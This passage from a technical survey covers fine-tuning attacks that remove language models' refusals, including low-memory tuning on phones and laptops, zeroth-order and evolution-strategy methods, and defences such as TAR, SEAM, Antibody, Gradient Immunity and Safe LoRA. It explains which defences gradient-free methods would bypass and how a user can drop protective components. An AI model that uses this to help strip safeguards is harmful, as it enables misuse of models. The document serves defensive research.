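Zeroth-order optimisation would make the messages much smaller, because a device would only have to send each step's seed and slope, about 8 bytes.

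### Comparison with standard fine-tuning attacks

Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning attacks by people who hold the weights and have powerful hardware, and by customers of a provider's tuning service. The table compares both kinds of attack with low-memory tuning on a device. The memory and file sizes for ordinary fine-tuning are for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| | Full fine-tuning on rented hardware | Tuning through a provider's service | Low-memory tuning on a device |
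|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data | The person tuning; the hosting company could inspect its machines | The customer and the provider | The device's user, and any app that does the training |
| Who can test the result | The person tuning and anyone who gets a copy | The provider, and the customer by asking questions | The user or the app |
| Hardware needed | About 128 GB of memory, plus activations | Any computer that can upload a file | A recent phone for up to 4 billion parameters; a laptop for about 8 billion |
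| Size of the file that carries the change | 16 GB, the whole model | None leaves the provider | Usually a few to a few dozen megabytes for LoRA; 8 bytes per step for MeZO |
| Who can withdraw the model | Nobody, once others have copies | The provider | Nobody for an open-weight model; the manufacturer, through updates, for a built-in one |

Of the three, only the provider's service normally lets an outsider screen the data, test the model and shut it down. Moving from a rented machine to a phone removes the hosting company but changes little else, because the person tuning controls the weights in both cases.

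A manufacturer can disable old adapters for its built-in model by updating the model, but this takes effect slowly. Apple's adapters work only with the model version they were trained for, so they stop working when the user installs a new version. A user who doesn't install the update keeps both the old model and the adapter.

An adapter's small size matters mainly for sharing. A person can email a 30 MB adapter or include it in an app update, while a 16 GB model is more conspicuous. The recipient needs the same base model but doesn't have to do any training.

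### Why a chat window is not enough

A chat user can't remove a model's safety training with a gradient-free method, even though such methods use only forward passes and every chat runs forward passes. MeZO, for example, has to shift the weights before it measures each loss and then change them again to keep the improvement, and a chat user can't change the weights.

A chat user can try random changes to a prompt and keep the ones that get more compliant answers. This search resembles an evolution strategy, but it changes the prompt, not the weights, so the model refuses other people's requests as before. For this reason, Li and colleagues exclude such prompt attacks from their survey of fine-tuning. They count four kinds of access that can lead to changed weights: adding examples to the training data, editing the weights directly, distributing an adapter for others to install, and uploading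 data to a provider's tuning service.

Gradient-free tuning can work without access to every weight. If a program runs a frozen model and accepts an adapter, the random changes can be made to the adapter. Evolution strategies can score the model's written answers, so they don't need its probabilities. This could matter for a closed model whose maker accepts adapters but provides no way to train them. Apple and Microsoft both gave developers gradient-based training for their adapters, so a gradient-free method would only have been a slower alternative.

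### If renting is cheap, do memory savings matter?

Being able to fine-tune on a phone or laptop may matter little to someone who wants to remove a model's refusals, because they can already rent a graphics card. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 removing refusals from a model with 70 billion parameters and two smaller ones. For many open-weight models, someone else may already have published a version without refusals that anyone can download.

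This objection is largely right about tuning models with tens of billions of parameters on personal devices. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes at least 35 GB of memory before training starts. No phone described here has nearly that much memory, and neither do most laptops. Anyone who wants to change such a model will probably use a data-centre card, and if the card can run QLoRA, they have little need for gradient-free methods.

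The cheap run by Lermen and colleagues used a low-memory method. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model would have needed at least fourteen 80 GB cards instead of one. The option to rent hardware is a good reason to worry less about fine-tuning on phones, but low-memory methods still matter because they made renting so cheap.

For a model with about 8 billion parameters, the choice between a laptop and a rented GPU matters less. Using a laptop saves a small fee and leaves no account or payment record with a hosting company. That may matter to someone who wants to avoid attention or can't pay for a foreign cloud service, but it was already possible to remove the model's refusals on a rented GPU.

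Phones make the most difference for models with up to about 4 billion parameters, because so many people already own the hardware. These small models are also likely to give the least useful harmful answers. In TamperBench, for example, a 0.6-billion-parameter model gave vaguer answers. That could change as small models improve and as phones start to run larger models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

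The objection doesn't apply to people who don't want to remove refusals. Someone who wants a model to write emails in their own style may tune it on a phone because they don't want to upload their messages to a rented machine. Memory savings make this possible for people who would never have rented a graphics card, and most of them won't think to test the result for refusals. A refusal test needs none of the user's data, so an app could run the same questions on the phone before and after training, and discard the adapter if the model had started answering requests it used to refuse.

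## Do defences against fine-tuning hold against these methods?

Researchers have proposed many ways to help refusals survive fine-tuning, but have mostly tested them against ordinary fine-tuning and sometimes against LoRA. None of the tests described here included a gradient-free attack, so we can only predict how a defence would perform against one from how the defence works. Every hardened model in TamperBench failed against at least one attack, which is a reason for caution.

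### Simulated attacks during safety training

A developer can attack a model before release and train it to withstand the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method they call TAR (tampering attack resistance). It starts from a model that already has ordinary safeguards and repeats these steps:

1. The program fine-tunes the model on harmful data for 64 steps, which changes the weights from θ to θ + Δ.
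2. At θ + Δ, it measures a loss that is low if the model still behaves safely, and computes the gradient of that loss.
3. It goes back to the original weights θ and updates them with this gradient, plus a second one that preserves performance on harmless text.

The training therefore tries to minimise

λ₁ · average of L_safe(θ + Δ) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where the average covers the simulated attacks and the two λs set the balance. Strictly speaking, Δ depends on θ, because an attack on different weights would take a different path. Calculating that dependence would require backpropagation through all 64 steps, so TAR treats Δ as a constant.

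The defence depends heavily on the choice of L_safe. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's loss, that loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again. For hazardous knowledge, they therefore maximise the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which is highest when every token is equally likely. This kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attacks. For refusals, they use the DPO loss, which is low if the attacked model still prefers refusals to harmful answers.

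TAR only slightly protected refusals against tampering. After five tampering attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average attack success rate on HarmBench, using prompts designed to get round refusals, was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. Before tampering, the rate was 31.4% with TAR and 14.7% without, so TAR made the original model easier to misuse. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. All five attacks changed every weight, so they provide no evidence about LoRA.

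TAR worked much better at stopping a model from relearning hazardous knowledge. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions, serves as a proxy for such knowledge, and guessing scores 25%. On the biosecurity questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different attacks. Models with other defences went back up to between 61% and 66% after attacks. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.

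Two of those 26 attacks used LoRA, and Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance to them was uneven. They attribute this to the simulated attacks, which all changed every weight. The average can hide such a weakness. If both LoRA attacks had restored the full 70.5%, the other 24 would have averaged 32.3%, only 3 points below the published figure. The average is irrelevant to an attacker, who can choose the method that works best.

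A developer can repair a known weakness in a defence by simulating the attack that exposed it. Tamirisa and colleagues did this with their defence, TAR. When they simulated one attack that had broken earlier versions, accuracy after that attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. The same approach could work for LoRA, but simulating zeroth-order optimisation would take a lot of computation. If it needs 30 times as many steps as gradient training, each simulated attack would take about 1,900 steps instead of 64, and TAR already uses eight 80 GB graphics cards.

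Long attacks are another weak point. TAR resisted attacks of 500 steps, far beyond the 64 it had trained against, but at 1,000 steps the result depended on the order of the attacker's examples. An outside evaluation found this first, and Tamirisa and colleagues then traced their own overly favourable results to a software fault that had reused example orders from training in the tests.

### Harmful training that ruins the model

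Another approach is to let the attack go ahead but make its result useless. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this by making two gradients point in opposite directions. If g_harm is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_safe the gradient on harmless ones, a small training step of size η on harmful data changes the harmless loss by approximately

−η · (g_harm · g_safe)

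where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries. If the gradients point the same way, the step helps with harmless tasks too. If they point in opposite directions, every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

Their method, SEAM, adds the cosine between the two gradients to the training loss, which pushes the cosine towards −1. A second term makes harmful answers less likely, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. A third term trains the model to refuse. Computing the exact gradient of the cosine would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so SEAM estimates it by comparing gradients at slightly shifted weights.

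The protection lowered Llama-2-7b's average on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the protected model was about as easy to fine-tune for harmless tasks. The table shows the results when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the protected and unprotected models on categories of harmful request that SEAM hadn't covered. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score for the answers, and ability is the average on the general tests, both in per cent.

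| Attack | Harmfulness, unprotected | Ability, unprotected | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strongest attack left a model that could do little more than guess on some of the tests. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. The weakest attack just met that definition, but no attack did so in their main tests, which used categories that SEAM had covered.

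Those tests included LoRA, which failed to bring back harmful answers. This is encouraging, because a defence against ordinary fine-tuning may not work against a method that can move the weights in fewer directions. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients of its harmful and harmless losses are g_harm = (1, 1) and g_safe = (−3, 1). A step of size η down the harmful gradient raises the harmless loss by 2η if it trains both weights, so the trap works. If the step trains only the second weight, it lowers both losses by η, and the trap fails. LoRA restricts the directions of change in a more complicated way, so testing is needed to find out whether the gradients still oppose each other in those directions.

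SEAM's trap also depends on the harmless data used to build it, which in these experiments came from Alpaca. Wang and colleagues tried several attacks adapted to SEAM and report that it withstood them, but they leave open whether a different attack could preserve the abilities the attacker wants. They also haven't tested very large models.

### A flat loss on harmful data

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that makes harmful examples less influential during training. It is designed for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload, where a few harmful examples may be mixed in with many harmless ones. The defence has two parts, one before the customer's training and one during it.

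Before the customer's data arrives, the provider trains the model to refuse and also reduces this quantity:

S(θ) = L_harm(θ) − lowest L_harm within distance ρ of θ

L_harm is the loss on harmful answers, which stays high as long as the model refuses. S is the most an attacker could lower L_harm by moving the weights a distance of at most ρ. For a small ρ, S is approximately ρ times the length of the gradient of L_harm, so the training moves the weights towards points where L_harm is almost flat. The zeroth-order safety training in *Aligned but Fragile* also aims for flatness, but in the loss on refusals.

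During the customer's training, Antibody weights each example in a batch separately. It uses the model's existing safety training to identify examples that look harmful and reduces their share of the update.

Flattening the loss makes sense as a defence when the data mixes harmful and harmless examples. If the harmful examples have gradients a hundredth as large as the harmless ones, they hardly affect the combined step. The argument is much weaker when all the data is harmful, because the attacker can compensate with larger steps. Adam does much of this automatically, since it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that lower curvature allows larger steps without overshooting, so simply flattening the loss is unlikely to stop an attacker. They add that a more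 selective form of flattening might provide some resistance.

Antibody nevertheless did fairly well on purely harmful data. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, tested it by tuning models on 100 harmful examples at a time. Across three sets of requests, the attack success rate on the tuned Llama-3.1-8B was 0% to 13% with Antibody and 37% to 78% without a defence. For Qwen3-14B, it was 4% to 19% with Antibody and 21.5% to 55% without a defence. However, they trained only the last five layers and used one group of settings, and someone who controls the whole run could try other settings.

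### Blocking the gradient with a protected component

Huang and colleagues propose a different defence, which requires the developer to keep a small part of an otherwise open model out of the user's control. The developer might encrypt this part or fuse it with neighbouring computations. It sits after the last layer and acts on h, the list of numbers that the layer produces for each token, in two steps:

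y = s · h, where s = hWhᵀ

h = y · (yWyᵀ)^(−1/3)

The first step multiplies h by a number s, and the second divides by s, because yWyᵀ equals s³. The model's output therefore stays the same. On all 500 harmless texts, the most likely next token was the same with and without the component.

W is a fixed matrix, built so that hW is close to zero for the developer's collection of harmful examples. During training, the program divides the length of hW by the length of h. If this ratio is below a threshold, the program sets the gradient to zero, so the layers before the component learn nothing from that example. Harmless examples should have ratios above the threshold, which lets their gradients pass through.

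After harmful fine-tuning, the attack success rate was exactly the same as before in all six combinations of model and data, between 1% and 7%. Huang and colleagues set the threshold high enough to block every harmful example in the developer's collection, and they gave the attacker examples from that same collection. Every gradient was therefore blocked, and the attack had nothing to train on. The result shows only that the gate works on examples it was built to block, which is a much easier test than new harmful data.

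The gate can also stop useful training. With two of the three datasets, all harmless examples got through, but with the third only 79% did for Qwen3-14B and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. When some unfamiliar harmful examples got past the threshold, the gate usually kept working after small updates, but large ones could break it. An exact version of W is possible only for tens of harmful examples. An approximate version can handle more, until harmful and harmless examples begin to overlap.

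Huang and colleagues exclude attackers who remove, replace or bypass the component. That is a big assumption, because the component doesn't affect the output, so an attacker could delete it without reducing the model's performance. The defence can be no stronger than whatever prevents attackers from doing this.

### Correcting a LoRA update afterwards

Safe LoRA leaves training alone and edits the result. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start by subtracting the weights of a base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the chat version:

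V = W_chat − W_base

They treat V as a record of what safety training changed, although it also includes everything else the developer did to turn the base model into an assistant. For each layer, the program projects the LoRA update ΔW onto the directions in V:

ΔW′ = CΔW, where C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The program then measures the cosine between ΔW and ΔW′ for each layer. A low value means the update points mostly away from the directions in V, so the program replaces it with the projected version. Layers with a high value keep their original update, which helps preserve what the user wanted the model to learn.

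Hsu and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 100 harmful examples and applied this correction. The model then averaged 1.18 on the five-point scale of Qi and colleagues, where 1 is safest. With a faster approximation, which uses VVᵀ divided by the Frobenius norm of V, the model averaged 1.055 and scored slightly better on conversation. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed the correction in about 11% of its layers and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in up to 35%.

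The results are more convincing than the explanation for them. If V is a square matrix of full rank, its directions cover the whole space, so C is the identity matrix and the exact projection changes nothing. The exact projection can only have an effect if V has a lower rank or rounding errors play a part. The faster version rescales each direction, often to almost nothing, so it isn't a true projection. For example, if V had a norm of 10 spread evenly over 4,096 directions, the faster version would shrink the update to about 0.24% of its size. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by deleting the update in the layers where the update does the most damage, which would still be useful.

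The method needs no training data and little computation, since it only multiplies matrices. It protects a developer who wants to keep a model's refusals, but anyone who wants to remove them can leave out the correction and use the original update.

### Which defences should work without backpropagation

Zeroth-order optimisation measures the loss directly, so a defence that changes the loss should affect it, but one that only changes the reported gradient should not. The table applies this distinction to the five defences, and its last column is based entirely on argument rather than experiment.

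| Defence | Attacks used in the tests | Expected effect on gradient-free fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Ordinary fine-tuning; LoRA for hazardous knowledge only | Slower, but it never trained against such attacks |
| SEAM | Ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA | Similar protection against zeroth-order optimisation; doubtful against evolution strategies |
| Antibody, first part | Ordinary fine-tuning of the last five layers | Some slowing, which larger steps may offset |
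| Gradient Immunity | Ordinary fine-tuning of the last five layers | Little or none |
| Safe LoRA | LoRA | The same as before, if someone applies it to the LoRA matrices |

Gradient Immunity is the clearest example of a defence that these methods bypass. Its gate acts only during a backward pass, which MeZO never runs. The protected component doesn't change the model's output, so MeZO computes the same two losses, and therefore the same slope, as it would without the defence. Evolution strategies also avoid the gate because they don't use a backward pass. This doesn't contradict the results of Huang and colleagues, who limit their claims to gradient-based training on examples, but it leaves a large gap in the protection.

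SEAM changes the loss, so the average zeroth-order step on harmful data does the same damage to harmless tasks as a gradient step of the same size. The random part of each step may do further damage. SEAM's effect on evolution strategies is harder to predict because they follow a score for the model's own answers instead of the loss on fixed ones, and SEAM isn't designed to make raising that score damage harmless tasks. Wang and colleagues cite Token Buncher, a separate self-destructing defence against harmful reinforcement learning, which also learns from scores.

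A plateau like the ones that TAR and Antibody create would leave zeroth-order optimisation with little slope to measure. If the slope is a hundredth of its usual size, the attacker can in principle take steps a hundred times as large. But the two losses that the method compares also become a hundred times closer together, and 16-bit rounding can erase the difference. The random part of each step could also move the weights off the paths that TAR's training covered, with unpredictable results. The uneven results with LoRA suggest that TAR is weakest on unfamiliar paths.

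A defence can also raise the curvature. In the earlier example, the loss is L = a² + 4b². Suppose the developer replaces the weight b with 10c. The model's outputs stay the same, but the loss becomes a² + 400c², and its total curvature rises from 10 to 802. Both gradient training and zeroth-order training must then take much smaller steps to avoid overshooting along c, so progress along a becomes very slow. SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues, does something similar to a few of a model's weight matrices without changing the model's answers. They tested it against gradient-based training, but the argument should extend to zeroth-order training because the penalty for overshooting depends on the total curvature.

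Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, including their own. An attacker who understands what the developer did can restore fast training with only a linear increase in model size. They conclude that these defences can still be useful against accidents and careless misuse, but that stopping a determined attacker will require something other than slower training.

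A model protected against fine-tuning can still be vulnerable to other attacks. Kuo and colleagues reported in May 2026 that methods that involve no fine-tuning raised attack success rates on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Who has to run the defence

A user who tunes a model on their own device normally chooses the training program. Antibody's second part and any screening of uploaded data are then absent, because the provider carries them out. Antibody's first part and all of TAR and SEAM are in the weights, so a user who downloads the model gets them too.

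Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits so that it can run on a phone could weaken even these defences if they depend on the exact shape of the loss. The same rounding weakened ordinary refusals in tests by Liu and colleagues. A developer who plans to release a 4-bit version should test attacks on that version as well as the original.

The manufacturer of a built-in model has more control because its software loads the adapter. Before allowing the adapter to run, the software could run a refusal test or apply a correction like Safe LoRA. Neither depends on how the developer trained the adapter, so both would apply equally to LoRA matrices from backpropagation, MeZO or evolution strategies. For an open-weight model, the app that does the tuning could offer the same safeguards, but a user could choose a different app.

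Safe LoRA would be practical on a recent phone. In the tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, LoRA changed two matrices in each of 32 layers, so the correction matrices would take about 2.1 GB at 16 bits. Only one has to be in memory at a time, with the rest in storage. Safe LoRA would suit someone who tunes a model on harmless messages and wants to keep its refusals. The alternative is to retrain the refusals afterwards, which had very mixed results in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

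Defences built into the weights could help such users without any effort on their part. A model protected with TAR improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions after harmless fine-tuning, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But Tamirisa and colleagues warn that if a user's data happens to contain some of the restricted material, the tuned model may perform badly at everything, and the user would probably not know why.

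### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Losing refusals matters less if the model has no dangerous knowledge. A developer can try to remove that knowledge through unlearning after pre-training, or keep it out by filtering the pre-training data.

Unlearning has a poor record against fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues tested several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning the model on related material, then measuring its accuracy on the biosecurity questions in WMDP. The table shows the results for three unlearning methods and TAR under the mildest and most aggressive attacks, with the number of training steps in brackets.

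| Method | Before the attack | Mildest attack | Most aggressive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% (120) | 67.1% (20) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% (510) | 65.1% (23) |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% (510) | 63.1% (46) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% (510) | 61.8% (66) |

All four methods initially reduced the model's accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. TAR withstood the mildest attack almost completely, but three of the four stronger attacks restored more than 60% accuracy within about 80 steps, and the fourth took about 130. This fits the original TAR tests, in which the defence was strong against attacks like those used in its training and unreliable against others.

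A model is unlikely to learn a specialist subject from scratch in 20 steps, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights and training made it accessible again, much as fine-tuning brings back answers that refusals had suppressed. If zeroth-order optimisation needs 30 times as many steps, it could restore the same knowledge in 600 to 2,000 steps. Lang and colleagues used zeroth-order steps for unlearning and found that it lasted longer, but they tested it only against gradient-based relearning.

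Filtering should be more durable because it leaves nothing to recover. An attacker would have to obtain the filtered material and teach it to the model, which takes more data and longer training than changing how the model opens its answers. The extra training could be a major obstacle on a phone, where long runs are slow and drain the battery.

There is also reason to expect filtering to work especially well against gradient-free methods. Anyone with the original weights can replay a MeZO run from its seeds and slopes. The seeds contain no information from the training data, so the slopes must hold everything the model learns. A run of 20,000 steps has 20,000 slopes, which at 4 bytes each take up 80 kilobytes, or about 13,000 words of plain text, and noise makes the useful amount far smaller. For evolution strategies with 30 copies and 500 iterations, the equivalent limit is 15,000 rewards,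 or 60 kilobytes. This may be plenty to stop a model refusing, but it is very little for teaching it a body of technical knowledge.

Filtering has limits regardless of the training method. Only the developer who pre-trains a model can filter its data, and filtering can't be added to open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Filters will miss some dangerous documents and remove some useful ones, especially in biology and chemistry, where the same facts are often both useful and dangerous. A user who has the missing documents can put them in the prompt and ask the model to explain them. Many harmful requests, such as those for threats, hate speech or fraudulent emails, require little more than the ability to write well, which no developer can filter out.
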